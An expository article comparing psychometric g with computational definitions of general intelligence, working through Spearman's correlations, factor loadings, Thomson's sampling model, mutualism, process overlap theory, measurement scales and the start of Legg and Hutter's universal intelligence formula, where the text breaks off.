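# Defining general intelligence: the g factor and computational measures of problem-solving ability

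## Two things called general intelligence

The term "general intelligence" refers to one concept in psychology and another in computer science. When psychologists give a large group of people a varied set of mental tests, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The g factor, or g, is a statistical summary of that tendency and dates back to a study Charles Spearman published in 1904. Computer scientists use the same term for a property of a single system, which is its capacity to solve many kinds of problems. The system might be a person, a dog or a program.

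g is a trait on which the members of a group differ, and finding it requires testing a group. Suppose a thousand identical copies of one program take twenty tests, and every copy gets the same twenty scores. The scores don't vary between copies, so there are no correlations to compute and no g factor. Each copy can still solve the problems it solved, and could do so even if it were the only copy.

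In a September 2022 comment on a_e_r's forum post *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that psychologists use "intelligence" both for the cognitive abilities that all humans share and for the individual differences that IQ tests measure. General intelligence in the sense of g refers to the second. Miller described g as "a psychometric concept, not a description of a cognitive ability", and called it a serious misunderstanding to picture g as a distinctive mental faculty.

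Another commenter answered with a definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, under which an entity is intelligent to the extent that the actions it chooses, based on what it perceives, tend to serve its aims. By this definition, even the bacterium *E. coli* is slightly intelligent, since it swims for longer when it senses more glucose. Miller accepted the definition and placed it near the shared-abilities meaning. He replied in October that problems arise when people conflate the two meanings, for instance when they imagine a superintelligence as "an IQ 900 person (whatever that would mean)". In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the political writer Richard Hanania suggested that this habit comes from long arguments over g, which have primed people to see intelligence as one linear scale running across species and machines, though he gave no data for this.

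A denial of general intelligence may also apply more to one sense of the term than to the other. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She argued that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Her argument counts against an all-purpose capacity much more than against g, which requires only that people who score higher than others on one test tend to score higher on the rest.

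### Attempts at a definition

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter spent years collecting definitions of intelligence. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists "70-odd" of them: 18 from dictionaries and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The distinction between trait and capacity does not match the division between psychologists and AI researchers. Most of the psychologists define intelligence as a capacity, even though psychologists have mostly measured a trait. W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems", for example, is hard to tell apart from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems". Arthur Jensen, a leading theorist of g, is unusual among the psychologists in defining intelligence as a general factor.

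Legg and Hutter found that the definitions have three features in common: an agent dealing with an environment, a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and an ability to cope when goals and environments change. Their own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In 1923, when Americans were arguing over the results of the Army's wartime tests, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a temporary definition, to be used until observation justified a wider one, and he regretted that his colleagues had not picked a more technical word. He then compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use that power. In this comparison, people who work slowly but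 accurately have less power but can do the same work given more time. Boring explained the low scores of some competent Army surgeons by saying that they had become competent late. The comparison moved from intelligence as a trait to intelligence as a capacity, because an engine has its horsepower whether or not there is another engine to compare it with.

A century later, Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, tried to write definitions that would serve both fields. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual-cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. Each definition has an operational version for people who build tests, in which the goal becomes a novel standardized task with "veridical scoring", so every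 examinee follows the same procedure and there is wide agreement on which answers are right. The definitions specify "maximal" capacity because people do not always use their full ability. The correlation between measured intelligence and how much someone typically engages in intellectual activity is only about 0.45.

The most important part of Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence is that the problems must be new to the solver. They cite two students who practised recalling strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, where a typical adult manages about seven. They count this as expertise, and note that in another study training on digits did not improve memory for letters. They fault Legg and Hutter for leaving novelty out of their definition. In 2024 they applied the same standard to AI systems and concluded that these had shown achievement or expertise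 more than intelligence, because developers often train them on items like those in the tests. But the requirement makes a score depend on the solver's past as well as its ability, and it is hard to establish which problems are new to a model trained on a large share of the internet.

Gignac and Szodorai treat intelligence as a capacity but general intelligence as a trait. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. They redefine it as the shared variance in the performance of many AI systems, which would show up as positive correlations between the systems' scores on different tasks. This follows the usage in psychology, but it means that no single machine could be an AGI, just as no single person could be a g factor. Few people outside psychometrics are likely to adopt this definition.

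### What a rigorous definition must supply

To be usable in a calculation, a definition of intelligence must specify what is measured, on which problems, on what scale, and relative to whom. Boring's definition specifies all four by referring to existing tests. It measures correct answers to the test's items and ranks each person among those who took it. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition specifies that success at goals is measured but not the rest, so they went on to write a formula for it.

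The choice of goals, problems and senses can bias a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but are trivial for a machine, and computers came to play chess well largely through brute-force search. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that used only pictures could underrate them. Legg and Hutter therefore want a definition that is formal, objective, usable as a test, and not biased towards particular senses, goals or hardware.

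They admit that the weighting of different areas is a fundamental problem. The choice of weights can change the ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores. For example, one solver might score 90 on word problems and 30 on shapes, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first solver leads by 60 to 55. If shapes count double, the second leads by about 57 to 50.

### Correlation and variance explained

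Correlation is the basic tool for working with a trait. The coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and compares how far each person stands from the average on two measures:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Say five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on vocabulary and, in the same order, 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 on puzzles. Both averages are 3. The products of the deviations add up to 6 and the squared deviations add up to 10 on each test, so $r$ is 6/10, or 0.6.

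Variance measures how spread out scores are, as the average squared deviation. The best straight-line prediction of the puzzle scores from the vocabulary scores accounts for 3.6 of the 10 units of squared deviation. So a correlation of 0.6 explains 0.6 squared, or 36%, of the variance. Likewise, a correlation of 0.67 accounts for 45% of the variance, not 67%, and the 0.45 correlation between intelligence and everyday intellectual engagement accounts for about 20%. Even professionals make this mistake, as Boring did when he took a correlation of "60 percent" to mean that an ability was 60% intelligence and 40% something else.

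A correlation also depends on which people are measured. In the example, removing the two people with the lowest vocabulary scores changes $r$ to −0.5, although the other three people's scores stay the same. Three people are far too few to support any conclusion about vocabulary, but selecting different people can change the correlation in large samples too.

### Rank, distance and ratio

IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, and a modern IQ is a norm-referenced score, which gives a person's standing within a group. Test-makers set the group's average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of the group. If everybody became twice as good at the items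 and the test-makers recomputed the norms, every IQ could stay the same. Legg and Hutter reject such a relative scale for machines because some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude, and because the comparison group changes with each advance in technology. They want an absolute measure that depends only on the solver and the problems.

Miller's IQ of 900 can now be interpreted, in a limited sense, as a rank. It lies 53 standard deviations above the average, which on the normal curve corresponds to one in roughly $10^{620}$ people. With about eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ near 195, and a higher score would not mean outranking anyone else.

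The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gives the hardness of minerals as the classic case. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so the first is not twice as hot as the second. Ratio scales, such as length and weight, have a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on these scales. Counts and durations are also ratio scales, so it is meaningful to report that one solver finished twice as many problems as another, or took half the time, whatever this implies about intelligence.

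Stevens put intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". He was still unsure in 1959, when his table of examples listed standard scores (scores counted in standard deviations, as IQs are) under interval scales with a question mark. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints the table. The difference between the scales matters when someone averages scores. If one team scores 1 and 9 and another scores 4 and 5, the first team has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. Taking the square root of each score preserves the order of the scores but puts the second team ahead, 2.12 to 2. If the original scores convey only order, neither comparison of means is meaningful.

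Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought that it did not measure intelligence. He wrote that it gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, found that Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for Americans, had underlined this phrase and written "meaning?" beside it. Michell interprets Binet as saying that the levels differ in kind. For example, one prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it has better guards, but there is no common unit for adding the two increases in security. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) similarly warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule.

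Not everyone accepts that a measure's scale type should restrict which statistics can be used on it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of Stevens's terms ignore both old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averages of ordinal scores often give fruitful results. The dispute matters little for ranking college applicants. But a claim about how much more intelligent one system is than another needs more than an ordering, and whoever makes it has to show where the extra structure comes from.

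### The item response curve

Item response models are one way to get it. They place solvers and problems on a single line, and in the simplest version the probability that a solver of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a problem of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When a solver's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.72, at every point on the scale, so equal differences in ability have a definite meaning. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. If the model fits, ability has an interval scale, but it is still meaningless to say that one solver is twice as able as another.

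The curve also explains why raw percentages mislead. If two solvers differ in ability by one unit, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time on a problem whose difficulty is midway between their abilities, a gap of 24 points. On a problem three units easier than the weaker solver's ability, they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, a gap of only 3 points.

All this works only if problems have roughly the same order of difficulty for every solver. That may be close to true among schoolchildren, but it isn't true of a child and a pocket calculator. Long division is hard for the child and trivial for the calculator, and the reverse is true of a simple question about a story, so a single $\theta$ cannot describe both solvers.

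Whether general intelligence is defined as a trait or a capacity has practical consequences for AI. OpenAI has suggested that its model GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, may mean that AGI has arrived or is imminent. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and still hasn't arrived by others. Some government policies already refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that varying definitions could change how those policies apply.

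## The g factor: how it is measured and what might cause it

Spearman's study introducing the general factor covered 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He began with the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, testing each one individually to find the smallest difference in pitch, brightness or weight that the child could detect about eight times out of ten. A teacher ranked the same children for cleverness at school, and the two oldest children ranked their schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school".

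At a preparatory school that mainly sent its boys to Harrow, Spearman used examination results in four subjects, adjusted for age. He tested 33 boys on pitch and obtained a ranking of musical talent for the 22 who took music lessons. These are the correlations he reported:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
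| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, so boys who did well in Latin and Greek, for example, also tended to be good at telling two notes apart. The correlations also shrink fairly steadily down each column and along each row, and Spearman thought this pattern was far too regular to be chance.

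Unreliable measurement lowers a correlation, because part of each score is then noise. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation between two kinds of measure, $p$ and $q$, by a figure for how well each kind agrees with itself:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{pq}}{\sqrt{r_{pp}\, r_{qq}}}$$

In the village school, the intelligence rankings correlated with the sense tests at 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sense tests with one another at 0.25. The corrected figure is 0.38 divided by 0.37 (the square root of 0.55 × 0.25), or slightly more than 1. Spearman averaged this with two other estimates, got almost exactly 1, and concluded that what the sense tests had in common was the same as what the intelligence rankings had in common. To check his method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target.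 Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have.

The method works, but it's fragile with 24 children. If the sense tests had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. Spearman nevertheless proposed a law that all branches of intellectual activity share "one great common Intellective Function" and that the rest of each branch is specific to it. He noticed an exception himself, which was that the common element of two Latin papers correlated at only 0.86 with that of two French papers, so closely related subjects shared something extra. He also warned that the law needed far more data before anyone accepted it.

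The positive correlations have held up very well. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post defending g, Dalliard describes a Minnesota study in which twins raised apart and their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold, and any theory of human intelligence has to explain it.

### One factor and four tests

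In Spearman's model, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score's distance from the group's average in standard deviations, $g$ is the person's standing on the general factor, and $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with $g$. The specific part, $s_i$, includes any ability that only this test needs, along with luck and measurement error. The specific parts do not correlate with $g$ or with one another. Two tests can therefore correlate only through $g$, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

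Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, block puzzles 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. The model then implies these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The squared loading of vocabulary is its correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with puzzles, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. That is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is the square root, 0.8. With real data, different choices of tests give slightly different answers, and factor analysis finds the loadings that best fit the whole table.

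The model can also fail, which makes it a real hypothesis. Take the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic times the correlation between puzzles and digits. Then take vocabulary with puzzles times arithmetic with digits:

$$0.56 \times 0.30 - 0.48 \times 0.35 = 0.168 - 0.168 = 0$$

Spearman called such a difference a tetrad. It is zero because each product contains all four loadings exactly once, so the remaining pairing, 0.40 × 0.42, also gives 0.168. The correlations from his schoolboys roughly fit this pattern. For classics, English, pitch and music, one tetrad is 0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54, or about −0.004. For French, maths, pitch and music, the corresponding tetrad is 0.075, a worse fit, but correlations from a few dozen boys always contain some noise.

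g explains a share of each test's variance equal to the square of that test's loading. For the four tests this is 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which averages 43.5%. Psychologists usually report 40 to 50% for real batteries. In one Scottish sample, the eleven subtests of the Wechsler adult scale had loadings from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for a symbol-copying task, and the average of the squares is 48%. The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the typical figure lower, at around a third, in his critical essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The share also depends on who takes the tests. The hypothesis known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns is that g explains less of the variance among people of higher ability.

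Some published percentages are higher because they are based on common variance instead of total variance. Common variance is the variation that tests share with other tests. Dalliard reports that g accounts for 59% of it in one American battery. In the four-test example, g explains 43.5% of the total variance but 100% of the common variance, because g is the only thing the tests share.

Nobody observes g directly, so testers estimate it by adding up scores. The total of the four tests would correlate with g at 0.87. With twelve tests, three at each loading, the correlation would rise to 0.95, because the specific parts increasingly cancel out. A long and varied battery can therefore measure g well even when no single test in it does.

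### Carroll's hierarchy and the case for studying g

Spearman's simple model fails with larger sets of tests. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic also share a factor that comes from schooling, on which each has a loading of 0.3. Their correlation then rises from 0.56 to 0.65, and the tetrad rises from zero to 0.027. Large batteries contain many such clusters, so psychologists added group factors, each common to some tests but not all.

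John Carroll published the best-known arrangement of these factors in 1993, after reanalysing hundreds of earlier factor studies. His hierarchy has many narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and g alone at the top. The broad abilities are fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and verbal skill), memory, retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and two kinds of speed. Raymond Cattell, who first distinguished fluid from crystallized intelligence, and his student John Horn had a similar list of broad abilities but put no general factor above them. Test-makers later merged the two schemes into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which leaves open whether g belongs at the top.

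The sociologist Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, argues that researchers should study g and stop arguing about how to define "intelligence". Some scholars use the word for the whole of Carroll's hierarchy. Others extend it to physical coordination, perceiving emotions, or everything that helps a person succeed in life. She accepts that all of these matter but thinks giving them one name confuses research. g is much more precise, because a researcher can extract it from a battery of tests, calculate how strongly any other test measures it, and compare it with evidence from genetics, brain science, schools and jobs.

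Her strongest evidence comes from outside the test scores. She reports that the genetic differences behind g account for most of the genetic differences behind the broad abilities, and that the broad abilities predict performance mostly through their g component, except in fields such as the visual arts, where spatial ability adds to the prediction. In her own work on occupations, she found that jobs differ mainly in the complexity of the thinking they require, which matches the main dimension on which people's abilities differ.

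All of this could be true without g being a single thing in the brain. Gottfredson writes that each gene variant has at most a minuscule effect on g, that its neural basis is spread throughout the brain, and that it is an "emergent property of the brain operating as a whole". A reader can therefore accept nearly all of her case and still ask why the tests correlate.

### A single resource

The simplest explanation of g is that people differ in the amount of some resource that every mental task uses. Spearman later suggested that this resource was a kind of mental energy. More recent candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency or plasticity of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, reviewed these proposals and found ample evidence that such properties play a major role in intelligence, but found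 that none was generally accepted as the single cause of g.

If a single resource explained why scores on different tests correlate, the correlations would disappear among people with equal amounts of it. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults. If it correlates with g to that extent and is related to the tests only through g, then comparing people with equal brain sizes would reduce the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic only from 0.56 to about 0.52, leaving almost all of it unexplained. A combination of several resources might explain more, but that would no longer be a single-resource theory.

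### Thomson's many small elements

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent more than thirty years arguing that correlations between test scores can arise without a common cause. In his model, the mind contains a huge number of independent elements, which he called bonds and which might be inherited, learned or a mixture of both. Each test draws on a fraction of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

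Say there are 10,000 elements, all equally important, and people's amounts of any one element are unrelated to their amounts of the others. Vocabulary draws on a random 64% of them, arithmetic on 49%, puzzles on 36% and digits on 25%. Vocabulary then uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic 4,900, and they can expect to share 64% of 49% of the pool, or 3,136. If a score is the sum of the elements a test uses, the expected correlation is

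$$r = \frac{3136}{\sqrt{6400 \times 4900}} = \frac{3136}{5600} = 0.56$$

This is the same correlation that the factor model gave. In general, tests that draw on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the elements have an expected correlation of $\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}$ (Tredoux, 2025). The square roots of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so Thomson's model reproduces the whole table and every tetrad vanishes. A factor analyst who saw only the scores would report a g that explains 43.5% of the variance, yet all four tests share only about 282 of the 10,000 elements, fewer than 3%.

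Thomson reported working out all 1,078,110 correlations in a model with twelve elements, before computers were available. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi observes that if the pool of elements is large, it makes little difference whether each test uses a fixed number of them or includes each one independently at random.

Tredoux replies that Thomson has only divided g into parts. In his view, every element can raise scores on any test that includes it, so a pool of such elements already amounts to general ability, and the fractions are simply loadings. The algebra partly supports him. In Thomson's model, the correlation between a test and a person's total across all 10,000 elements is $\sqrt{p_i}$, which is exactly the test's loading, so g corresponds to a definite quantity. But that quantity is a sum, so two people can have the same total with quite different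 elements, and raising one element would do nothing for the tests that don't use it. Tredoux is right that the model contains something general, but the model still differs from Spearman's explanation.

Spearman objected that sampling would leave hardly any differences between people. This is a serious problem if there are very many elements. For example, if vocabulary draws on 6,400 elements, and each contributes 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 15, then vocabulary scores average 640,000 with a standard deviation of only 1,200, or about 0.2% of the average. Thomson answered that some people might have better elements in general, but this would bring back a common cause.

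Van der Maas and colleagues list three other objections, based on data, that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should presumably draw on few elements. Second, visual scanning and memory scanning seem unrelated but correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, some brain injuries damage one ability and spare the rest, whereas sampling would suggest a general decline. These points are strong evidence against purely random sampling, but weaker evidence against a version in which related tasks draw on neighbouring elements.

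### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient.

They compare the mind to a lake. An ecologist who measured the water quality, plants and fish in many lakes might find that lakes that did well on one measure did well on the others. A factor analysis would then yield a general factor of lake health, but nobody would need to look for a substance that causes it, since the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Their model borrows its equation from population biology:

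$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The level of ability $i$ is $x_i$, and $a_i$ is how fast it grows. On its own, it would level off at a limit $K_i$, which might reflect the size or speed of the brain systems involved. The weight $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

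so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were independent and the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as a single resource might make them do, the abilities also correlated at about 0.5. In the mutualism simulation, the limits were independent, but each ability helped every other with a weight of 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the data well.

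The limits average 3, but each ability also gets help from the 15 others, so the abilities settle at an average of 12 (3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12). Solving the 16 equations together shows that each ability is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all the limits. Because that sum affects every ability, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.51. People with a high sum do well on everything, but one person's sum may be high because of memory, another's because of language, and a third's because they have no weak spots.

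The result does not require equal weights. The correlations stay positive on the whole when some weights are zero or negative. If abilities help others in their own group more (0.08) than those outside it (0.02), the simulated scores have four group factors with a general factor above them, much as in Carroll's hierarchy.

Mutualism can also explain why test performance in the first three years of life has almost no correlation with performance at 18, and why the correlation becomes high only later in childhood. In the model, neither the starting levels of the abilities nor their speeds of growth affect their final levels, so early scores predict little. This is suggestive evidence for mutualism, but infant tests may simply measure different things from adult ones.

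### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, keep Thomson's idea of overlapping samples but propose that a test draws on two kinds of mental process. Some are specific to a type of content, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention and are useful for almost any demanding task. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain how this accounts for both main features of the data: all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of executive processes, and similar tests cluster because they also share specific ones.

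In a simplified version, every test uses a random 50 of 100 executive processes and a random 50 of the 100 processes for its own kind of content. A verbal test and a spatial test each use 100 processes and share 25 executive ones on average, so they correlate at 0.25. Two verbal tests share 25 executive and 25 verbal processes on average, so they correlate at 0.5. These correlations produce a general factor and a verbal factor, although no process is common to every test.

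Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is formative, meaning it is an index built from its parts. A cost-of-living index is formative because it depends on the price of bread but doesn't affect that price. In a reflective measure, the thing being measured causes the readings, as the temperature of a room causes several thermometers to show similar readings. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to the 2016 paper, suggests that g may be formative in biology but is probably reflective in psychology. Many unrelated features of the brain might add up to something that then behaves as a single trait in people's thinking.

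### Does a general factor follow automatically?

Shalizi's essay makes the broader objection that finding a general factor is no evidence for a general cause. If all the correlations in a table are positive, some weighted sum of the tests must, by algebra alone, correlate positively with every one of them. The only real finding is that the correlations are positive, and factor analysis restates it.

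Algebra does not guarantee that the factor will be large, so Shalizi generated 1,000 tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests to see how large it would be. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance. It described 43% with six tests, and 29% when he capped the correlations at 0.5. A share of 40 to 50% is therefore not remarkable in itself, given correlations of ordinary size.

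He also ran a version of Thomson's model with eleven tests, the number in an older Wechsler scale, and 2,766 independent abilities. Every test could draw on 500 of these abilities, and the rest belonged to one test each. Only three abilities were used in all eleven tests. The first run produced a factor that described 47.8% of the variance and passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. That percentage was high by chance, as the average over 1,000 runs was 29%.

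Dalliard agrees with the algebra but denies that psychologists get positive correlations because they design tests that way. The researchers who developed the revised Woodcock-Johnson, a 1989 American battery, thought that g was a statistical artefact and set out to measure separate abilities. Its 29 subtests all correlate positively anyway, from 0.05 to 0.73. When Carroll reanalysed the data, most of the tests had higher loadings on g than on the abilities they were supposed to measure. The CAS, a battery based on a theory that rejects g in favour of four separate mental processes, turned out to measure the same g as a later version of the Woodcock-Johnson. Jean Piaget's tasks for studying stages of childhood also have a strong general factor, though the sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates correlations.

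On test design, Dalliard's argument is stronger. People with every incentive to find independent abilities have repeatedly failed to find them. The psychologist J. P. Guilford came closest, reporting that up to a quarter of the correlations in his studies were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a later reanalysis that corrected for this found that all the correlations were positive.

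Dalliard also points out that the three batteries in the Minnesota study gave statistically indistinguishable g factors, and claims that Thomson's model would predict a different g for each. But the model predicts the same g if every battery samples at random from the same large pool. The expected correlation between any two tests is then $\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}$, whichever batteries they belong to, and Spearman's correction gives a correlation of 1 between the batteries' general factors. The Minnesota result does rule out models in which each battery draws on its own separate pool.

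What remains of the dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Shalizi concedes that his argument doesn't disprove a single cause, and also that Thomson's model fits too well, because it passes one-factor tests that real intelligence tests fail. Dalliard, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *g a statistical myth* quotes him, holds that whether people can be placed on one scale of intelligence is a separate question from what the brain is like. Both positions can be true. A useful scale is compatible with a great many independent causes, just as a car's size is a useful summary of its weight, length and horsepower. (Shalizi's students extract exactly that factor from data on cars.)

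### Evidence that could separate the causes

More test scores from adults on a single occasion won't show what causes g. Van der Maas and colleagues show that their simplest mutualism model and a factor model with equal loadings imply identical correlations, and Thomson's model can match any set of loadings. Heritability doesn't help much either. Shalizi notes that height and blood fat are both heritable, so their sum is heritable, though nobody thinks the sum is a real trait. If each of Thomson's elements is partly genetic, g will be as well.

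Following the same children for years is more promising. Mutualism implies that a child with an unusually good vocabulary should later improve more in reasoning than other children with the same reasoning score, and vice versa. If a single resource drives both abilities, vocabulary should add nothing to the prediction once researchers have accounted for that resource. But no test measures either ability perfectly, so a better vocabulary may just mean that the child's reasoning score was too low.

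Experiments would be stronger evidence. In the simulated mutualism model, raising the limit of one ability by 1 point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by 0.19. On the single-resource theory, improving an ability specific to one test should leave scores on the others unchanged. Gottfredson finds no compelling evidence that any training programme has raised g, since the apparent gains either fade or fail to spread to other tasks. This seems to count against mutualism, but it is not decisive, because training that raises an ability without changing any limit has no lasting effect in the model. The abilities return to their earlier levels. A better test would change the limit of one ability alone, which nobody knows how to do.

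Brain injuries that impair one ability and spare the rest are hard to reconcile with the theory that tasks draw on randomly scattered elements. Process overlap theory can explain them, because damage to the processes for one kind of content should affect fewer abilities than damage to executive processes. A single-resource theory can also explain narrow damage, by attributing it to specific parts rather than the shared resource. A measurable property of the brain that accounted for most of the correlations between tests would be much stronger evidence for a single resource, but the known candidates so far fall well short.

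Current evidence gives the least support to the two extreme explanations of g, a single known resource and purely random sampling. It is not yet enough to choose confidently among mutualism, process overlap and some mixture of several broad resources.

### What an IQ score cannot state

Whichever explanation is right, an IQ score compares a person with a norm group and does not measure an amount of anything. Factor analysis cannot measure an amount either, because it first converts each test score into a distance from the group's average.

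The ratio between two IQs is as meaningless as the ratio between two Celsius temperatures. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of 100, but that doesn't make them 1.3 times as intelligent as the average person. The ratio depends on the scale the test-makers chose. If they had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 700 and 500, and the ratio would be 1.4. On the scale that factor analysts use, the scores are 2 and 0, and the ratio is undefined.

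Gottfredson, who defends IQ tests as measures of g, agrees that their scores do not describe what people at different levels can do, so she had to collect separate information on jobs and training to find out. Carroll defined an ability by the difficulty of the tasks a person can perform successfully under favourable conditions, but an IQ score such as 130 does not specify that difficulty.

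## Intelligence as success across all possible environments

Legg and Hutter wrote a formula that scores a solver by what it achieves, without comparing it with other solvers. They started from their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expressed each part mathematically.

### Building the formula

The solver is an agent, $\pi$, that takes turns with an environment, $\mu$. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given everything that has happened so far, and the environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. What goes on inside the agent doesn't matter, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Like animal researchers, Legg and Hutter use rewards because many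 of the things they want to test can't understand instructions. The drawback is that a low score may only mean the agent never worked out what the task was.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle and pays the agent if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

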